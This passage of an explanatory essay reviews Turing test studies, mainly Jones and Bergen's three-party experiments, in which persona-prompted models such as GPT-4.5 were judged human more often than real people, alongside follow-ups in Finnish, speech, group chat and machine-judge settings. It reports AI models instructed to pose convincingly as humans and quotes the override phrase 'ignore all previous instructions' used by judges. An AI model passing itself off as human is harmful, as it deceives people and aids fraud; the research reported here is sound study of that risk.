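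GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, also met the criterion for passing. The researchers had predicted that GPT-4 would beat it, but found no significant difference. Both models used the same persona prompt, which may explain much of their success.

The 2025 version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* has a stronger result. In a second experiment, with students, judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people human 71% of the time. GPT-4o, which had the same prompt as GPT-4, therefore met the human standard, at least in a two-party test. The researchers had also become more careful, and claimed a first robust pass only "on some interpretations."

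Judges need the chance to ask their own questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), new human judges and AI models read transcripts of earlier games, and they took GPT-4 for a human more often than they did the actual humans. Judges who held such conversations live in 2024 had identified the actual humans as human more often than GPT-4.

### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen announced their first three-party results in March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. PNAS published the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. It describes two five-minute experiments and a longer one added later.

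The first experiment used 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who received course credit. The second repeated it with 158 paid participants from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide. Judges also gave their confidence and a reason for their decision.

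In the persona prompt, the researchers told the model to act as an introverted young person who knew about internet culture and used slang. They had picked this prompt, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta's model), after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier exploratory study. That is a fair way to choose, because they then tested the winning combinations in new games.

The prompt without a persona still told the model that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was "to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also included the rules, a description of the interface and recent news.

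Each participant judged four rounds, facing GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of these models without it, and a control (ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona). Each judge met the strongest machine only about once, so a few gullible judges couldn't add many wins to its total.

After exclusions, there were 1,023 games. The win rates were as follows:

| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
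| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The main one was that judges would do no better than chance against the two models with personas. They also required ELIZA, their manipulation check, to score clearly below 50%. Both held among students and among online participants. A more ambitious hypothesis was that the models would score significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 did so in both groups, but LLaMa did so only with online participants.

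GPT-4.5's result is solid. The margin-of-error calculation from the previous section gives a range of 67% to 78%, well above 50%. LLaMa's pass with the students is much weaker. Its range is 36% to 55%, so the students may well have been able to identify it somewhat more often than not.

The same caution applies to the models without a persona. Among online participants, GPT-4.5's 42% was not significantly below chance, so a loose rule would count it as another pass. But that figure comes from only 76 games, and the range runs from 32% to 53%. The students easily identified both models when they had no persona. Jones and Bergen sensibly say that the models did not robustly pass without one.

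GPT-4o's 21% is no measure of what that model could do. With a persona, it had scored 77% in the two-party test with students.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with a 15-minute limit to address the obvious complaint that the earlier games were short. They recruited 205 people from Prolific and didn't let anyone finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

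Judges mistook GPT-5 for the human in 59% of 150 games, LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% of 151, and ELIZA in 17% of 95. They again failed to beat chance against the two language models. GPT-5's rate was only just significantly above 50%, and LLaMa's was not significantly above it.

The five-minute limit wasn't the only reason the models passed, but longer games may have made passing harder. LLaMa is the only language model that appeared with the same prompt and the same kind of judges in both versions, and its win rate dropped from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute games. A drop that large would happen by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence. In the five-minute games, judges who spent longer on LLaMa were more often right, but judges in the 15-minute games did no better when they exchanged more messages.

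GPT-5's 59% can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 76% in the same way, because the model and the time limit both changed and either might explain the lower score.

### What judges asked and what gave machines away

Turing expected judges to ask about sonnets, chess and sums. Only 12% of the five-minute games involved questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human. A game could fall into several categories.

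The most successful judges typed nonsense or hit random keys, much as Joseph Weintraub had recommended after winning in 1991, or they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions." Few judges did either. Jones and Bergen point out that these messages may not explain the judges' success, because people who think of typing gibberish may be better judges anyway.

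Questions about the weather or human experiences were the least effective at exposing the machine. This counts against Mitchell Kapor's prediction that a judge could expose a machine by asking what it was like to have a body and a life. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can answer such questions easily because they have been trained on so much text about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. However, these judges mostly moved on after a message or two, whereas Kapor's judge would have continued this questioning for two hours.

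In the 2024 two-party test, judges who asked about human experiences had been right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths 78%. The difference may be partly because the 2024 figures include games with weaker machines, and perhaps also because questions that expose one generation of models don't expose the next.

Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing style. About 27% of their reasons concerned things like typos and wording, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Others wrote that they could "just tell." Judges were more accurate when they relied on how a witness handled questions (one judge noticed a witness who always asked a question back) or on what it didn't know. One judge chose correctly because a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know."

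Ignorance has therefore become evidence of being human, which is nearly the opposite of what a test of intelligence is supposed to reward.

Some judges also picked ELIZA as the human because they found it sarcastic or thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. In the 2023 experiment, a few had reasoned that it was "too bad" to be a current AI. These judges weren't necessarily gullible, since they expected an AI to be polite, helpful and verbose, and a crude program from the 1960s was none of those things.

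Knowing about AI helped judges surprisingly little. In 2023, judges who said they understood language models did better than others, mainly because those who knew nothing did badly. In the later experiments, neither knowledge of models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably helped.

### How a machine can beat a real person

GPT-4.5 could win 73% of its games because it matched the judges' idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Jones and Bergen add that a machine can also do better by not behaving as judges expect an AI to.

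One cue is enough to produce the effect. Suppose half of real people use slang and type carelessly, and judges look for this style. If only one witness shows it, the judges pick that witness as the human. Otherwise, they guess.

- **A machine that always types neatly.** The person is the only careless typist in half the games, and the judge gets those right. In the other half the judge guesses. The machine wins 25% of the time.
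- **The same machine, told to type carelessly, which it does in 90% of games.** It is the only careless typist in 45% of games and wins them all. The person is the only one in 5%. The judge guesses in the remaining 50%, so the machine wins another 25%. Its total is 70%.

These invented numbers are close to the real ones, and the machine is equally intelligent in both cases. Looking for careless typing is sensible because it catches a machine that types neatly, and it backfires only when someone has told the machine about this check.

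This may also be part of why the machines did worse against the students. The persona was a slangy 19-year-old. The student witnesses were 21 on average and presumably typed a lot like that, while the online participants averaged 39. If 70% of people in the example typed carelessly instead of half, the machine's win rate would fall from 70% to 60%. But the students were also better at catching ELIZA, which had no such persona, so this can't be the whole explanation. They asked more logic and maths questions, shared a campus, and were more accurate with all but one of the judging strategies.

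A sceptic could call a 73% win rate a failure, since anyone who always picked the less convincing witness would have been right in 73% of these games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how convincing they are. If two humans competed as witnesses, one would often be chosen more than half the time, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as the model if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

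Their reply works well if the worry is that machines can pass as people online, because being a bit too convincing doesn't make that harder. It is a weaker defence of the word "indistinguishable", which fits the 56% result much better than the 73% one.

### Why the models needed a persona

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. Without it, GPT-4.5 scored higher than ELIZA in both groups, but neither difference was statistically significant. With the two groups combined, the difference is probably real. Wellyanto and colleagues reasonably say the whole effect depends strongly on the prompt.

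Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass. They argue that every program needs instructions from somebody, and that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's by hand. A language model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model permanently so that it needed no persona prompt, and it would be strange if that changed the verdict.

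They do think the failure without a persona is informative because, as Bergen said, models may be better at appearing human than at working out what that requires. But a person overcame this limit by writing instructions, which suggests it wasn't fundamental.

Superficial tricks alone can make a machine win if the judges rely on superficial cues. In the typing example, the machine wins 70% of its games with a single trick because the judges rely on a single cue. Jones and Bergen therefore go too far when they argue that superficial faults might make a machine lose but superficial tricks alone couldn't make it win, since it has to look more human than half of the real people it meets. Real judges did rely heavily on style. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's success rate was 35% when the prompt told it to make a few spelling mistakes, and 50% when an otherwise matching prompt told it to make some.

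A model still has to be capable enough to use the persona well. In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 fooled judges in only 4 of 28 games with the prompt that took GPT-4 to 50%. A newer version of GPT-3.5 did reach 50% in 2024 with nearly the same prompt, so the model may not have to be very capable. The three-party experiments don't show how capable it must be, because they didn't include a weak language model with the persona, which would have been a more useful control than ELIZA.

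It is also unknown how special this prompt was. Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. But in 2023, the same researchers found that small edits to a prompt had unexpected effects and that most of their prompts did badly. Good prompts may be easier to find now that models have improved, but the researchers tested only one persona in the three-party experiments, with small changes for each group.

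### Few messages, ordinary judges and one research group

Five minutes split between two witnesses leaves little time for conversation. In the five-minute games, the median conversation had about eight messages, so the machine typically replied about four times. Eugene Goostman's judges sent it between four and nine messages. In the 15-minute games, the median rose to 22 messages, or roughly eleven replies, which is still closer to small talk with a stranger than to the oral examination Turing described.

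The judges were students earning course credit and paid online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests could recruit experts in AI or psychology, offer incentives, and let judges practise with feedback. Their judges didn't learn after each round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to improve. In the 2023 experiment, where players did find out, they got better at spotting the machine as they played more games.

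The human witnesses came from the same pool as the judges, and participants alternated between the two roles. Witnesses were told to convince the judge that they were human, but some surely tried less hard than a person competing for money would. The ELIZA games limit how much of the models' success this can explain, because the same people, making the same effort, beat ELIZA about three times in four, and five times in six in the longer games.

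Almost all of this evidence comes from one group. Jones and Bergen led the 2023, 2024 and three-party studies and used much the same interface throughout, so a mistake in how they recruited or matched participants could affect several results. They have released their data, analysis code and anonymised transcripts, which makes mistakes easier to find. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party games to test how well language models do as judges. But reusing transcripts can't show whether new human judges would make the same mistakes as the original ones.

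Segersven and Henttonen ran an independent Finnish experiment with new judges. They expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but their model met a criterion they had registered in advance. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This supports the San Diego result but adds little precision, because with so few games the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%. Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result.

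## Whether the result survives harder tests

Most of the San Diego judges had five minutes and only a few replies on which to base their decision. Other teams have run the test with a different time limit, language, medium or set of judges. Machines failed badly in some of these experiments, but those were not always the ones that look hardest.

### Thirty-seven games in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues set out to run the imitation game as Turing described it in 1950. At the University of Canterbury, they put the judge in one room and the witnesses in another. The judge had two laptops, one for each witness, and gave the verdict by sticking a labelled note on each laptop. An experimenter watched from outside by video link. The games had no time limit, and the researchers excluded any group whose members already knew each other.

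In 37 games, the witnesses were a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023. In another 37, they were a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, which gave the researchers the error rate that Turing's scoring rule requires.

Judges took the man for the woman in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. They took GPT-4-Turbo for the person once. To pass, it had to cause errors about as often as the men did, and it fell far short. Allowing for chance, the true rate at which it fooled judges was probably below 15%.

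The men's score of 57% estimates the pass mark that Turing actually proposed. Given the small number of games, it is compatible with the 50% that most experimenters use. GPT-4.5's 73% in San Diego is higher than both, but it came from different judges. The judges also differed within Canterbury, where more than half of the participants in the man-woman games studied computer or data science, and the researchers excluded such students from the games with the machine.

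### Time limit, model or prompt?

The August 2026 version of the Canterbury paper calls other researchers' claims of a pass premature. How well its own experiment supports this view depends on why GPT-4-Turbo failed where other models passed.

The time limit probably isn't the main reason. Canterbury judges took 14 minutes on average to decide about the machine, and GPT-5 won 59% of the 15-minute games in San Diego.

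The model's age explains only some of the gap. The 2024 two-party results for GPT-4, a close relative, suggest that it would win roughly 41% of three-party games. GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its San Diego games. If GPT-4-Turbo had also had a 21% chance of winning each game, it would have done as badly as it did in fewer than one in 500 repeats of the test. It also did worse than ELIZA, which won 23% in San Diego. GPT-4-Turbo is better at conversation than a keyword program from the 1960s, so something about the set-up must have lowered its win rate.

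The Canterbury prompt is the most likely cause. It told the model to use formal language, write no more than two sentences, answer questions "strictly" and seldom ask one back. It also told the model to make frequent grammatical errors, which fit poorly with formal language, and to wait before replying, which a language model can't do by itself because the surrounding software controls when its text appears. The San Diego prompt told the model to use slang and a casual manner. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, GPT-4 scored only 6% with its worst prompt and settings, which is well within the range consistent with the Canterbury result.

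The judges probably mattered too. Each Canterbury participant played a single game under supervision, while San Diego participants played eight rounds in a row. If some of the San Diego judges were guessing, more careful judging could lower a score like ELIZA's a lot, but it wouldn't obviously lower GPT-4.5's.

Any team could settle much of this with little effort, because Meta has published LLaMA's parameters. The team could give LLaMA the San Diego persona prompt and run it through the Canterbury procedure. If judges still caught it 36 times out of 37, the San Diego passes would look fragile. As things stand, a 2023 model with an unhelpful prompt failed a careful test, which is a weak reason to call a different model's pass premature.

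### Finnish, with a prompt the model wrote

Segersven and Henttonen changed the language and who wrote the prompt. They expected Finnish to be harder for models because they are trained on much less of it than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from formal written Finnish. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2 in 36 three-party games with no time limit.

The researchers told the model about the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt for a convincing imitator. The model wrote instructions to act as a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types fast, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question and doesn't try to seem intelligent or helpful. The instructions also ruled out lists, textbook structure and "continual friendly validation." The researchers added only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human witness's answer to the same question.

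Judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The researchers summarise this with an identification ratio, which is correct verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the total. Here it is (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or about 0.03. A ratio of 1 would mean judges were always right, and 0 would mean they were right as often as wrong.

Thirty-six games are too few to establish a tie, even though the ratio looks like a perfect one. The verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97 ÷ √36, or about 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If the true average were 0.36, with the same share of undecided judges, 64% of verdicts would be right and 28% wrong. The experiment therefore can't rule out that judges could usually tell the machine from the person. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 360 games.

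The games were also less demanding than their length suggests. They lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but every participant was judging one game while answering questions in another, and judges had to explain themselves after each pair of answers. Judges typically asked five questions, so the machine gave about as many answers as in San Diego's five-minute games and fewer than in the 15-minute ones.

Matching the length of the answers probably helped the machine, since models tend to write too much by default. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge this, but point out that length would otherwise have exposed the model without testing its knowledge of Finnish life. Both points about the design seem right to me, so a second experiment without the length rule would be worth running.

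The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score. Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish in 23 of their question-by-question verdicts, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose the answer with a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna." In older imitation games between human groups, language had been the most reliable clue.

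Questions about what AI can and can't do worked best, with a ratio of 0.29, compared with 0.14 for questions about memories, feelings and tastes. Without the 58 verdicts that judges based on language, the ratio for the remaining 120 rises to about 0.13. So the judges might have narrowly beaten the model if someone had told them beforehand that it could write slang.

### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

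Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges assessed the work of 636 people and 37 AI systems.

Three of the tasks involved language. People and machines wrote captions for pictures, gave the word that another word brought to mind, or chatted. Judges then saw one response at a time and said whether it came from a human. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, gives these results:

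| Task | Human responses judged human | Machine responses judged human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture captions | 67% | 54% |
| Word associations | 58% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% |

Judges did only a little better than guessing, with about 57% of verdicts right on captions and conversation and 53% on word associations. The word-association result is unsurprising, because a single word gives a judge almost no evidence. More surprisingly, judges called Blenderbot, an older chatbot, human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, while they called conversations between two people human 64% of the time.

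The other three tasks were visual: estimating colours, naming the objects in a picture and predicting where people would look. Zhang and colleagues conclude that machines are close to being able to deceive judges in these tasks too. They also found that a system's skill at imitation was barely related to its scores on standard performance measures. That fits Bergen's view that these tests measure humanlikeness, since a model can get better at naming objects without naming the ones a person would pick.

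None of these judges could ask questions, which can matter a lot. For an earlier version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, first posted in 2022, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same time. Judges identified the machine every time, whether the game allowed 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges.

Live questioning was only one of several differences between the app's test and the recorded chats. The app's judges compared two witnesses, chose their own topics and knew they were looking for a machine, while the people in the recorded chats had been talking about films and sport. The model's prompt matters too. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges also asked their own questions, and they still called GPT-3.5 human half the time. Live questioning can expose a machine only if the judge asks something it handles badly.

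### Voices

A spoken test gives a machine more ways to fail than a written one. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty-eight volunteers from ten countries and regions recorded conversations with the systems in a studio, and most conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people then listened to recordings in English or Chinese and judged whether the second speaker was human.

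Judges called the machines human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. All nine systems failed by a wide margin, even though the researchers had made the test easier by evening out the pauses between speakers. The researchers had also removed many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because the machines couldn't yet interrupt.

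The machines' delivery was a bigger problem than their words. When Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities, the machines came close to human scores for logical coherence and for remembering what somebody had just said. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they agreed and apologised too much. For example, one might respond to hearing about a five-day trip to Korea by calling it an absolutely amazing choice.

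Synthetic voices reading lightly edited human conversations also scored below real people, which confirms that a synthetic voice alone lowers the score. But they scored higher than most of the nine systems, so the voice doesn't fully explain why those systems scored below people.

The listeners made their judgements by September 2025, and voice systems have improved since. Tavus's video system may well do better than all nine voice systems, but its callers weren't looking for a machine. A pass in typed conversation in early 2025 clearly didn't carry over to speech that year.

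### Groups

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) ran the Turing test as a group chat in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*. Their system placed 17 people and 19 AI agents in rooms of four for three minutes at a time, without telling anyone how many of the others were human. Afterwards, both the people and the AI agents had to name the humans in their room.

People scored 72%, but that may not mean they could tell humans from machines. According to the paper, an answer counted only if it named every human and nobody else, so guessing would succeed one time in eight. That is hard to reconcile with another of its findings, that half of the guests people named as human were machines. The figures are more consistent if 72% is the share of individual labels that were correct and about 28% of the other guests were human. In that case, calling everyone a machine would also have scored 72%.

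People had some ability to recognise each other, since half of their picks were human, compared with about 28% if they had picked names at random. But the machines weren't hard opponents. They ran on small open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and they talked too much. They sent about three and a half times as many messages as people did, and their messages were more than three times as long as people's, which averaged five words. Group chat may be a harder setting for a machine, because it has to judge when to keep quiet, but this experiment is weak evidence of how a strong model with a good prompt would do.

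### Imitating one particular person

A machine that can pass as a human might still fail to pass as a specific person the players know. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the paper's lead author, with 20 of his friends as players. They gave the model a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system also searched ten years of his chats, about 434,000 messages, for the 50 most relevant passages.

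The friends didn't know that a machine was playing. In ten rounds, one friend judged while another friend and the machine both posed as the author, and the judge picked the machine seven times. In another 20 rounds, the machine played against the author himself, and judges picked him 13 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, as the researchers say. The true rate at which judges prefer the real author could be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

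The human baseline makes the result less impressive. When groups of three friends played without a machine, judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also no better than chance. The rules forbade personal questions outside the set topic (one topic was how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof), so judges could not ask the obvious questions to tell their friends apart. The author was also playing two games at once in the rounds against the machine.

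When the machine failed to pass as the author, it had often overdone the imitation. Friends complained of too many emojis, and one noticed that it used the author's "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, though he normally saves it for the end. Asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

### Machines as judges

Changing the judge affects the result more than changing the setting. *Inverse Turing Bench*, which Cameron Jones co-wrote, gave machines pairs of transcripts from the San Diego five-minute games and asked which witness was human. The people who had questioned those witnesses live were right in 55% of the 557 pairs. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 78%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns such as how predictable the words are, was right in 89%.

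The persona prompt fooled the language models as well as the people:

| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when it had the persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the live games | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 were nearly perfect at spotting machines without a persona, but only modestly better than guessing when the machine had one. The overall figures imply about 270 pairs in which the machine had a persona, so even 59% is unlikely to be luck. But the headline figure of 78% greatly overstates how well a language model can spot a machine with a persona.

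GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona, but it caught ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 caught ELIZA every time. GPTZero looks for the traces that language models leave, and ELIZA isn't a language model. Because GPTZero doesn't follow the conversation as a person does, it can miss ELIZA and still catch GPT-4.5, a  pattern that would seem strange in a human judge.

These scores may not hold for newer witnesses. The best judges were released after the models they were judging and may have learned from those models' output during training. Other machine judges have done badly. The AI agents in the group chats were right 47% of the time, and nine general-purpose models averaged 45% on the speech recordings, where people scored 73%. But a model that Li and colleagues trained for the speech task reached 96%.

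### A difference that judges miss

A Turing test result doesn't show why judges failed to tell a machine from a person. The machine's words may contain no clue, in which case nobody could do better, or they may contain a clue that the judges overlooked.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They used short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking. Each of 3,824 people read one story with two correct answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5, and had to pick out the human or the machine. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges.

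To find out whether the answers contained clues to their source, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on 12 features, including length, typing errors and punctuation. It separated human answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time. GPT-5 wrote more like a person without being asked to, but the statistical model still separated its answers from human ones 93% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found that people were worse at telling machine answers from human ones with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, people's scores fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to find the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human's. One reason seems to be that judges still treated length as a sign of a machine, although GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, doesn't write much longer answers than people do. They also gave too little weight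 to GPT-5's dense punctuation and lack of typing errors.

GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same scale, whichever answer it had to find. GPT-4 did much worse, and when asked to find the human answer, it tended to pick its own.

This experiment used single written answers, so it doesn't show what would happen in a conversation with a model that was trying to pass. But *Inverse Turing Bench* used real Turing test transcripts, and GPTZero's score of 89% means that those also contained plenty of clues, which the San Diego judges overlooked.

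Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person depends on who or what is judging. In San Diego, students and online workers couldn't reliably tell GPT-4.5 from a human, but a piece of commercial software could do so quite well from the same text. Headlines leave out who was judging, so readers picture a machine whose conversation is the same as a person's.

The detector doesn't cancel the pass, though, because Turing's game tests what a human judge can do, and the Long Bet's rules bar judges from getting help from machine intelligence. Detection is also weak evidence about ability. A handwriting expert can tell two accountants' ledgers apart without learning which accountant is better at arithmetic, and GPTZero may rely on equally superficial clues. For someone concerned about fraud, the detector's result matters more than the human judge's, because a bank can run a detector even if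 its customers can't tell the difference.

### Would expert judges do better?

If the clues are there, people who know about them should catch more machines, and some evidence suggests that they do. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine responses more accurately than other judges. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In the story experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's answer and no longer relied on length.

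But those frequent users were no better at finding the human answer, and familiarity with AI hadn't reliably helped the San Diego judges either. Perhaps familiarity helps people recognise a model's ordinary style but helps less once a persona prompt has changed that style. The Finnish judges who relied on slang weren't ignorant of AI, since 83% of those who signed up for the study used language models.

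None of these experiments had trained or expert judges converse live with a 2026 frontier model. Kapor had that kind of judge in mind when he bet against Kurzweil. The newest model in the text tests was ChatGPT 5.2, and its judges were volunteers who could win a gift card but got no reward for a correct verdict.

Training such judges shouldn't be difficult, since they could practise on Jones and Bergen's published transcripts and check each guess against the answer. After a week of practice, a judge with an hour for each witness would probably be much harder to fool than the students and online workers who judged GPT-4.5.
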